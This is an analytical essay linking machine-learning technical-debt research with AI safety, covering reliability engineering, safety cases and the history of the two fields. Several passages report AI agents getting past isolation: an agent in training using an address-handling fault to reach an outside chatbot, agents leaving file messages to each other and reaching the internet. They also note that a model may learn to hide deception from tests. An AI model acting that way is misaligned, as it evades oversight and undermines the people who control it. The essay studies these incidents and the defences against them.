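A team that ranks its technical debt by the harm it could do, not only by the time it wastes, is already doing some safety engineering. Some people think AI developers mainly need to do more of this, as carefully as the builders of aircraft and refineries do. Others think advanced AI lacks something this kind of engineering depends on. Another criticism is that *Concrete Problems* overlooks the companies that run AI systems and the people those systems affect.

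### Three of the problems in real deployments

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real cases of three of the five problems. Their newest references date from 2020, so the cases are older than today's language models.

Self-driving cars are an example of the safe exploration problem, because companies collect training data on public roads, where other road users share the risk. Uber hired test drivers to collect the data, while Tesla used its customers' cars. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her while she was crossing outside a crosswalk. Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had a fatal crash in Florida because it failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky.

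The Uber operator had been looking at a phone, so the case resembles "absent supervision", a problem that safety researchers described in 2017. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the US, found that Uber's managers could check on operators after their drives but "rarely did so". It blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the car at any moment, a property that researchers call safe interruptibility, but had come to rely on Autopilot too much to react.

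Raji and Dobbe conclude that the safety features worked in both cases and that people failed to engage with them. This is too generous to Tesla, since the board also found that using the steering wheel to check the driver's attention was ineffective, which is a design fault that engineers can fix. The cases also don't fit safe exploration well, because neither car was trying an action to find out what would happen. The truck against the sky looks more like distributional shift.

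Raji and Dobbe's main case of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest in which Netflix released anonymized subscriber records so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Researchers showed how to identify subscribers from the data, a class action followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The harm was to people outside the company, which fits what Amodei and colleagues say about externalities. But *Concrete Problems* assumes a designer who would avoid the harm if it were easy to specify. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the second contest if US law hadn't protected video records so strongly. Companies face less legal risk over screen addiction, and it has not meaningfully changed their decisions.

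Some harms occur before the system acts. Developers of face recognition need millions of faces to train and test it, poorly paid workers label disturbing material, and large models take a lot of computing power, which adds to climate change. An impact penalty would miss these harms because it measures what changes once the agent starts to act. Amodei and colleagues set privacy and fairness aside as separate subjects, so leaving these harms out of a list of accidents is hardly a mistake, but the omission matters more to anyone who treats that list as a complete account of AI safety.

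The example of the scalable oversight problem is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy laws kept patients' records from the system, so it used official guidelines and journal articles instead. This closely matches the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016, in which a proxy replaces a true objective that is out of reach. The system's advice was often too general to help in the clinic.

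Watson was also slow to change. In 2018 a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular mutation. US regulators approved it on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. The guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe suggest that this rigidity led to the project's end, but the drug can't have contributed, because the article they cite on the hospital's break with Watson appeared in 2017. They also suggest, more usefully, picking tasks that suit machine learning. The most successful Watson launch had been a project on genetic data, which laboratories record consistently.

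Raji and Dobbe want safety researchers to study mistakes in engineering practice, test their theories on real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. The stages of work they consider neglected, from specification to integration and maintenance, are much the same as those covered in the two debt papers, which they don't cite. They picked their cases to fit the definitions, so we can't use those cases to estimate how many failures are institutional. But the Uber crash shows that a company can have a sensible safeguard and not use it.

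### Borrowing from other industries

AI developers who neglect engineering practice could borrow it from industries that take it more seriously. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued for this in posts quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) In 2021 Achiam wrote that with the safety practices common in other engineering fields, "we'll get there". He counts himself among those who worry about human extinction, but he called their rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he asked for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

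The posts contain little argument, but several failures described so far support them. A second person checking the installation could have saved Knight Capital, proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and Uber's managers only had to use a tool they already had. None of these remedies required new research. Until developers routinely take such steps, it is hard to tell which of their problems need new research.

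However, investigators could explain all of these failures afterwards. These cases are weak evidence about failures nobody has noticed, or about systems so capable that nobody could isolate them and still use them.

### A refinery's standards

A former ExxonMobil risk assessor who has worked to these standards comes to a very different conclusion from Achiam's in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published the essay in December 2025, but the views in it are the engineer's own.

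A refinery's risk assessors plot each danger on a grid by yearly probability and consequence, usually rounding the probability to the nearest power of ten. The largest single risk that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. It may tolerate larger risks temporarily while it schedules repairs, and it may shut down the whole plant because of the worst ones. Crewed spaceflight is an exception, since NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the actual failure rate is closer to 1%.

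For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the median estimate of its probability from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk from AI by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, both measures together would leave a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Even 1 in 20,000 is about 17 times Compton's limit.

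The starting figure comes from a survey of opinion, whereas a refinery can draw on decades of records. The engineer also concedes that the figure covers a whole field instead of one project's yearly risk, and that it leaves out the benefits of AI. A sceptic could reasonably put the probability far lower, but it would have to be very low to fall within the range refineries accept, since their limit for a single death is 1 in 10,000.

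The MIRI essay does not support the view that established practice would provide most of the safety needed. The engineer writes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans. The industrial rule that still applies is that a mature industry does not start an operation unless it can show that the operation is safe enough. Applying that rule to frontier AI would mean halting it immediately, a possibility that anyone who wants AI companies to behave like refineries has to accept.

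The engineer also borrows a distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Refineries inspect for hidden failures. If an emergency valve has a 2% chance per year of getting stuck, the chance that it is stuck at any given moment averages about 1% with yearly inspections and less than 0.1% with monthly ones.

Inspection works for a valve because the valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Developers inspect a model by putting it in a simulated situation where deception would be to its advantage. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise the tests and hide its deception. In the second case, the training has hidden a failure that was previously visible, and more frequent tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

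### What a specification needs

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a direct reply to Achiam by a physicist who spent about five years at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the sensor in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

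The physicist says such teams manage this by knowing exactly what the device must do and in what conditions. They understand the device well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They design tests to produce a lot of data, because a device can pass a test and still behave differently from the calculation, which is a sign that the engineers have missed something. They build the device only after all this, with careful checks at every stage and an organisation that investigates near misses.

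The argument against Achiam is that the first steps are impossible for the AI that companies most want to build. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise. But a company might want an AI that can found and run a business like Amazon, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. The AI would be valuable because nobody could tell it in advance what to do. The debt papers give the same reason, on a much smaller scale, for using machine learning at all.

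One could instead specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. The physicist replies that an AI that follows the letter of a list will find loopholes however long the list is, and that an AI that follows the spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. But an AI that follows the spirit may still need more guidance, because reasonable people disagree about questions such as what a model should tell someone who asks for medical advice. A long document can settle what the developers want. The physicist is right, though, that writing it down doesn't give anyone a way to show that the model will comply.

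A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI companies already do much of what Achiam asked for. According to the commenter, a large part of safety work on systems such as ChatGPT is writing "a giant spec" for how the model should respond to prompts such as requests for a bioweapon or questions about its own consciousness, and the spec grows as models improve. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. The commenter broadly agreed with the physicist about AGI and was explaining why the argument seems wrong to people who work on current models. A behavioural spec also lacks part of what an engineer would expect. The sensor's specification limits the noise, and a calculation shows that the design will stay within that limit. The commenter mentions neither error tolerances nor any such calculation.

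Another commenter proposed more modest goals, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. The physicist compared this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail completely at high speed in cold rain. The physicist argued that increasing the model's abilities gradually doesn't solve this problem, because at some point AI systems will get their first real opportunity to seize power, and no safe test can reproduce that. This is what *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift, in a case where the first mistake may be irreversible.

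A third commenter, with a background in distributed computing, suggested treating AI systems as unreliable parts and using redundancy, as engineers do with servers. This is a good idea as long as the parts fail independently. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1%. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss the same 10%.

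In the essay, the physicist calls engineering practice "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time, but admits to not knowing how to apply it to AGI, where a specification might have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions. The physicist and Achiam therefore disagree about whether developers can begin applying it now or must first understand their models much better. Developers can begin with the parts that don't require this understanding, such as a switch that cuts a data centre's power, which another commenter proposed.

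### A map of debts and hazards

Software engineering researchers have tried to connect technical debt directly with safety. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 papers on debt in AI systems, selected from 1,351 search results. They sorted the debt-like problems they found into 31 types, in seven classes according to cause. They then linked the types to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities, and collected 34 guidelines for dealing with them, eight on safety and 26 on security.

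Many entries come from the debt papers, including pipeline jungles, undeclared consumers and feedback loops. Others are newer, such as "dispensable dependency", an unused software package that stays installed. In the review's example, a scanner finds a serious security flaw in a package that the team had replaced months earlier. The package is dead code in the 2015 paper's sense, but it also gives an attacker a way in.

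The map classifies what researchers have written, so it can't establish that any debt causes any hazard. As with "evaluation blindness", giving two failures the same name doesn't show that they have the same cause. Every search required words such as "technical debt" or "anti-patterns", and would have missed a safety paper that didn't use them. The examples also tend to be illustrations. In one, a bank renames some fields in its transaction data and its fraud detector starts flagging honest customers, but Tukur and colleagues name no bank.

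Researchers could test the map by comparing the rate of harmful incidents in systems with and without a given debt. If 5% of systems without the debt and 10% of systems with it had an incident each year, a study would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The review describes one study of roughly this size, in which Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 others. It examined shortcuts that programmers had admitted to in their code but didn't directly address safety.

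The study also has smaller problems. The researchers report 31 debts in most places and 32 in another, and they give the number of guidelines as both 34 and 16. They agreed on their labels by discussion, so we don't know how often they first disagreed. They date the idea of machine learning debt to 2015, overlooking the 2014 paper. Their definition of AI safety, operating "reliably without causing unintended harm", combines two properties that safety engineers keep apart.

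### OpenAI's safeguards

AI companies are already adopting safety practices while this debate continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers a model from research through use by staff to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to a new stage. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody.

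Much of this would be familiar to refinery engineers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites general standards for managing AI risk, including ISO 42001. The clearest example of reliability engineering is the halt system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It connects to every job in which a research model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. If the halt system fails, output stops too, just as a well-designed emergency valve closes when it loses power. Sculley and colleagues had recommended this kind of automated response, which could have helped Knight Capital.

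The time before the decision can matter much more than the 35 seconds. On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in the handling of internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. Its monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for this one kind of event.

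Other safeguards look like ordinary practice but have to deal with a system that may work against them:

| OpenAI's measure | Ordinary counterpart | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access at each stage | Canary release | Even at the staff stage, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code |
| Three barriers between training and the internet | Access controls | The system behind the barriers may look for a way through |
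| Replaying recorded coding sessions before staff use the model | Testing on logged data | Testers look for bad conduct as well as wrong answers |
| Testing how easily people can monitor the model | None in the debt papers | A model may cheat without writing down that it intends to |

In the July breach of Hugging Face's systems, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages as files in an internal store of software packages and reached the internet through the same service. In the debt papers' terms, the agents were undeclared consumers of that store, and the remedy would be the same, to restrict access. But they differed from an ordinary undeclared consumer, a colleague who will probably ask for permission if access is restricted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that isolated environments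 alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. No test in the debt papers resembles this, because engineers had no reason to expect a click model to attack its servers. The results are harder to interpret than those of a pressure test. If 300 independent attempts all fail, OpenAI can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. That is little evidence about a more capable model, which may find a method the others didn't.

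To decide whether all this is enough, OpenAI wants to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", since new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. This is close to the physicist's objection. OpenAI can't yet calculate how its models will behave in conditions where nobody has tested them, as the builders of the solar probe's sensor could for their device. According to 日本時事新聞, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, rather than on alignment alone, to prevent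 harm during research.

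## Shared authors, institutions and meeting places

OpenAI's safeguards combine production engineering with AI safety research. A decade earlier, when the debt papers and *Concrete Problems* appeared, two separate groups worked on these subjects, with some contact between them. We can trace that contact through author lists, acknowledgements, references and workshop programmes, but these are much weaker evidence of whether one group's ideas changed what the other wrote.

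### Counting the overlap

| | 2015 debt paper | *Concrete Problems* | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10 | 6 | Nobody |
| Employers | Google (all 10) | Google Brain (3), Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI (1 each) | Google |
| People thanked by name | 19 | 29 | Jeff Dean |
| References | 17 | 170 | 2 works |

The 2014 debt paper adds nobody to this count, since all eight of its authors also worked on the longer version. (Google's web page for the 2014 paper by Sculley and colleagues leaves out two of them, Gary Holt and Daniel Golovin, so anyone who counts from such pages will get slightly different totals.)

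The ten engineers had the same employer as the three researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. This shows only that contact would have been easy, because in a company with 20,000 engineers, most pairs of engineers never meet.

The mention of Jeff Dean in both papers is not much more informative. Sculley and colleagues list him among colleagues who helped shape their thinking, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for discussions and comments, but neither group says what he contributed. Dean was one of Google's most senior engineers, and many people there would have asked for his opinion.

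Peter Norvig co-wrote a 2012 article on Google's "hybrid approach to research", which Sculley and colleagues cite when they recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same teams. Four years later he gave Amodei and colleagues detailed feedback on their draft. He therefore knew one of the engineers' main remedies, though we don't know whether he mentioned it in his feedback.

The two shared references are the 2014 debt paper and the Bing paper by Bottou and colleagues. (The 2015 debt paper credits the 2014 one to "A. Anonymous", presumably a leftover from anonymous review.) Both groups cite the Bing paper on feedback loops, so their accounts of loops may be similar because of this shared source, even if neither group learned from the other.

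Amodei and colleagues cite the 2014 debt paper in two passages, one on reward hacking and one on contracts. These citations are better evidence than a shared employer, because they show that at least one of the six knew the paper and thought it relevant. But they don't credit it in either passage with suggesting any of their five problems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also leaves production engineers out of its survey of other communities that work on AI safety. The survey covers researchers who verify the software in physical systems such as aircraft, "futurist" groups concerned with superintelligence, earlier public calls for safety research, and work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. It may omit the engineers only because the main text had already discussed related work within machine learning. Still, the omission suggests that "Concrete Problems" treats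 the debt paper as a useful source and not as work from a neighbouring field.

### Steinhardt's essay

The clearest link between the debt papers and *Concrete Problems* is an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the latter paper's six authors. He published it in June 2015, as a doctoral student, about six months after the Google engineers presented their first debt paper. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (Steinhardt, 2015), he asks whether AI deserves as much attention to safety as other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it also needs precautions that engineers don't normally take.

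He answers yes to the first question, even for the short term. In a part headed "Ordinary Engineering" he argues that machine learning lacks good methods for building systems that are transparent, modular and robust, and that work under well-understood assumptions. He doesn't blame the researchers, many of whom he considers good software engineers. The trouble, in his view, is with the models that their programs produce, which tend to have four faults:

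- Opaque: a model may have hundreds of thousands of parameters, so people struggle to see how it reaches a prediction.
- Monolithic: a model has no separate parts with clear jobs.
- Fragile: accuracy can collapse when the data change. One program that identified names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar.
- Poorly understood: researchers have few practical ways to tell whether a model trained in one situation will work in another.

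In describing the second fault, Steinhardt quotes the engineers' slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and cites the 2014 debt paper as his first reference. He adds that a pipeline of smaller models can be even harder to manage than one large model, because developers optimise each smaller model for a particular range of inputs.

He tentatively answers yes to the second question, for the long term. He worries about cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to control, and a very capable AI that pursues too narrow a goal. Engineers can judge a bridge's safety from a few well-understood properties, such as tensile strength, because it has only a few tasks, but an AI might have many, and its abilities might change too quickly for trial and error.

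Steinhardt also argues that an AI will acquire knowledge more easily than values. An AI that learns a false fact can notice the mistake when its predictions fail, but it may never get such feedback if it learns the wrong values.

Amodei and colleagues write that this essay and Paul Christiano's posts on AI control "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". They also cite the essay for the point that accidents arise in almost any engineering discipline. So one of the authors had read the debt paper a year earlier, used it in an argument about safety, and then drew on that argument for *Concrete Problems*. This may also be why *Concrete Problems* cites the 2014 version of the debt paper, although the longer version had been out for months.

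*Concrete Problems* does not include entanglement, the idea Steinhardt took from the engineers, among its five problems. Fragility is on the list as distributional shift, but Steinhardt had cited other research for it. Narrow goals, which became side effects and reward hacking, came from the part of his essay on extraordinary engineering. *Concrete Problems* puts its five problems in a single list and drops the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary engineering.

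Much of the list also draws on work that predates the debt papers. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong on agents with reduced impact, a 2011 paper on agents that deceive their own senses, a 2012 paper on safe exploration and a 2000 paper on reweighting data after a distribution shift. They say they drew heavily on an informal essay by one of the paper's six authors for their main approach to scalable oversight. The 2014 debt paper is therefore more likely to have influenced the two passages that cite it than the choice of problems.

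### The safety researchers' own network

Steinhardt and Dario Amodei had much closer ties to other people concerned about advanced AI than to Google's production engineers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting that Holden Karnofsky called with both of them and MIRI's leaders in October 2013. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often thought MIRI had a bad strategy. The meeting took place more than a year before the first debt paper and almost three years before *Concrete Problems*.

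In August 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, also consulted Steinhardt about computer security. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), it wanted to know whether some security research would become important only once AI was much more capable. The following year it supported a workshop he helped organise.

Acknowledgements give a rough measure of the difference. Of the seven people Steinhardt thanked for feedback on his essay, three later appeared in *Concrete Problems*, Christiano as a co-author and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead in the acknowledgements. For the 2015 debt paper, the figure is one out of 19. The comparison is not quite fair, because Steinhardt worked on both the essay and *Concrete Problems*, but it does show which circle the safety paper came from.

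### Workshops on reliable machine learning

Workshops offer better evidence of contact, because they put people from both groups on the same programme. The Google engineers presented their 2014 paper at a workshop for people who build software. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, the workshop's organisers, Quiñonero-Candela, Turner and Amatriain (2014), complained that much publicly available code was "disorganized, undocumented, and buggy", and so a poor guide to writing software for real use. Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela is another link between the two literatures, because he co-wrote the Bing paper and *Concrete Problems* cites his work on dataset shift.

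Steinhardt's call for papers, *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (April 2016), announced a workshop in New York on June 23, 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Steinhardt and his five co-organisers, who included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, wanted methods with guarantees that would keep AI "robust and beneficial in the long run". *Concrete Problems* appeared the same month as the workshop. In it, Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor, and their passage on contracts cites a workshop paper about repairing trained models, close to their citation of the debt paper.

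A second workshop followed at NIPS in Barcelona on December 9, 2016, and this time the organisers used the engineers' vocabulary. In Steinhardt's second call, *NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (September 2016), the stated purpose was to "strengthen the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems". The sponsors were the Open Philanthropy Project and two centres with links to Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER, however, described the event as a way to "embed safety in the wider field" and counted 29 papers "in AI safety".

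The programme in the workshop book from NIPS (2016) began with remarks by Steinhardt. Martin Zinkevich then spoke on "Rules for Reliable Machine Learning", and D. Sculley followed with the ML Test Score, the checklist for production systems. Later talks covered adversarial examples, exploitable bugs in machine learning software, ways to learn reliable objectives, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The book also lists a talk by Sculley on a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Judging by their titles, three of the 12 talks were about building or running machine learning systems.

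According to conference listings, Zinkevich gave an invited talk, *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016), so the organisers had sought him out. Sculley gave a contributed talk, *What's your ML Test Score?* (2016), which normally means that the authors had submitted the work themselves. People on each side had therefore approached the other.

Sculley also had an obvious alternative in *Machine Learning Systems*, a meeting for people who build such systems. Its 2015 NIPS listing describes its aim as bringing together researchers in machine learning and in computer systems, and a workshop with the same name took place in Barcelona the day after Steinhardt's. The checklist would have suited that audience too, so Sculley may have deliberately chosen to bring it to a meeting with safety sponsors.

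The day ended with a panel discussion titled *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*, a question either group might have asked. The NeurIPS listing doesn't name the panellists or summarise the discussion, and the programme doesn't show who stayed to listen or what they learned.

Comparing the calls for papers is one way to look for influence. NIPS's *CFP* (2014) lists the topics for the 2014 workshop, and a call from ICML (2017) lists those for the third workshop on reliable machine learning, in August 2017.

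| Workshop | Topics in the call for papers |
|---|---|
| Software engineering, December 2014 | Ten topics, including scaling, prototyping, systematic testing, design patterns, and the interface between algorithm designers and software teams |
| Reliable machine learning, June 2016 | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| Reliable machine learning, December 2016 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
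| Reliable machine learning, August 2017 | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |

The two views of failure partly overlapped from the start. All three calls on reliable machine learning include the question of what to do when a system's behaviour affects its own training data, which the engineers called a direct feedback loop. The calls also cover how people can monitor large systems to find out whether they are performing well, which is much the same reason the debt papers give for monitoring.

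After the Barcelona meeting, however, the topics moved closer to those of *Concrete Problems*. The 2017 call adds reward hacking by name, but nothing on configuration, data pipelines or unused code. ICML's official description of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* no longer mentions reliability engineering and refers more generally to "reliability in machine learning". The organisers hoped to attract researchers in reinforcement learning, game theory, cognitive science and other fields, but the description does not mention software engineering. The talks by Sculley and Zinkevich may have influenced individual listeners, but they had no visible effect on the next call.

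The new topic on human factors is a partial exception. The workshop's organisers ask what happens to a system's guarantees when its users adapt to it, make poor decisions or even work against it. The engineers had also described systems whose users change their behaviour in response. But the organisers included specialists in human-robot interaction, so they did not need to get the idea from the debt papers.

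### Citations in return and later careers

The debt papers came out before *Concrete Problems*, so only the engineers' later work could have cited it in return. The most likely place is *What's your ML test score?* (Breck, Cai, Sculley and colleagues, 2016), the version that Sculley presented in Barcelona six months after *Concrete Problems* appeared. Its abstract is about testing and monitoring production systems and does not mention accidents or AI safety, but the paper itself could still cite *Concrete Problems*. Even if it doesn't, the engineers may have read it.

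Sculley's later research moved closer to the safety researchers' concerns, notably in the 2020 paper on underspecification. But a shared interest in distributional shift is weak evidence of influence, because statisticians had studied the subject long before the engineers or the safety researchers did.

The table shows employers at only one point in time. By August 30, 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), Amodei was working with OpenAI, where John Schulman already was. Christiano had also done a small part of his work on the paper there. One of the three links through Google had therefore ended within about two months of publication. By 2021, Steinhardt was an assistant professor at UC Berkeley. Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021) lists robustness, reward hacking and scalable alignment among his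 subjects, and describes his recent work on a test of language models' knowledge in many fields.

None of these moves took a reliability engineer from a production team to an AI laboratory. Such a move would be a more direct link than a citation, because the engineer would bring working habits as well as ideas.

The closest link between the engineers and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is Amodei's earlier work on speech recognition. He was the lead author of a 2015 paper on a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin, and Amodei and colleagues say that some of them had seen overconfident errors while training such systems. They could therefore have learned about silent failures from their own work, as the Google engineers had from theirs.
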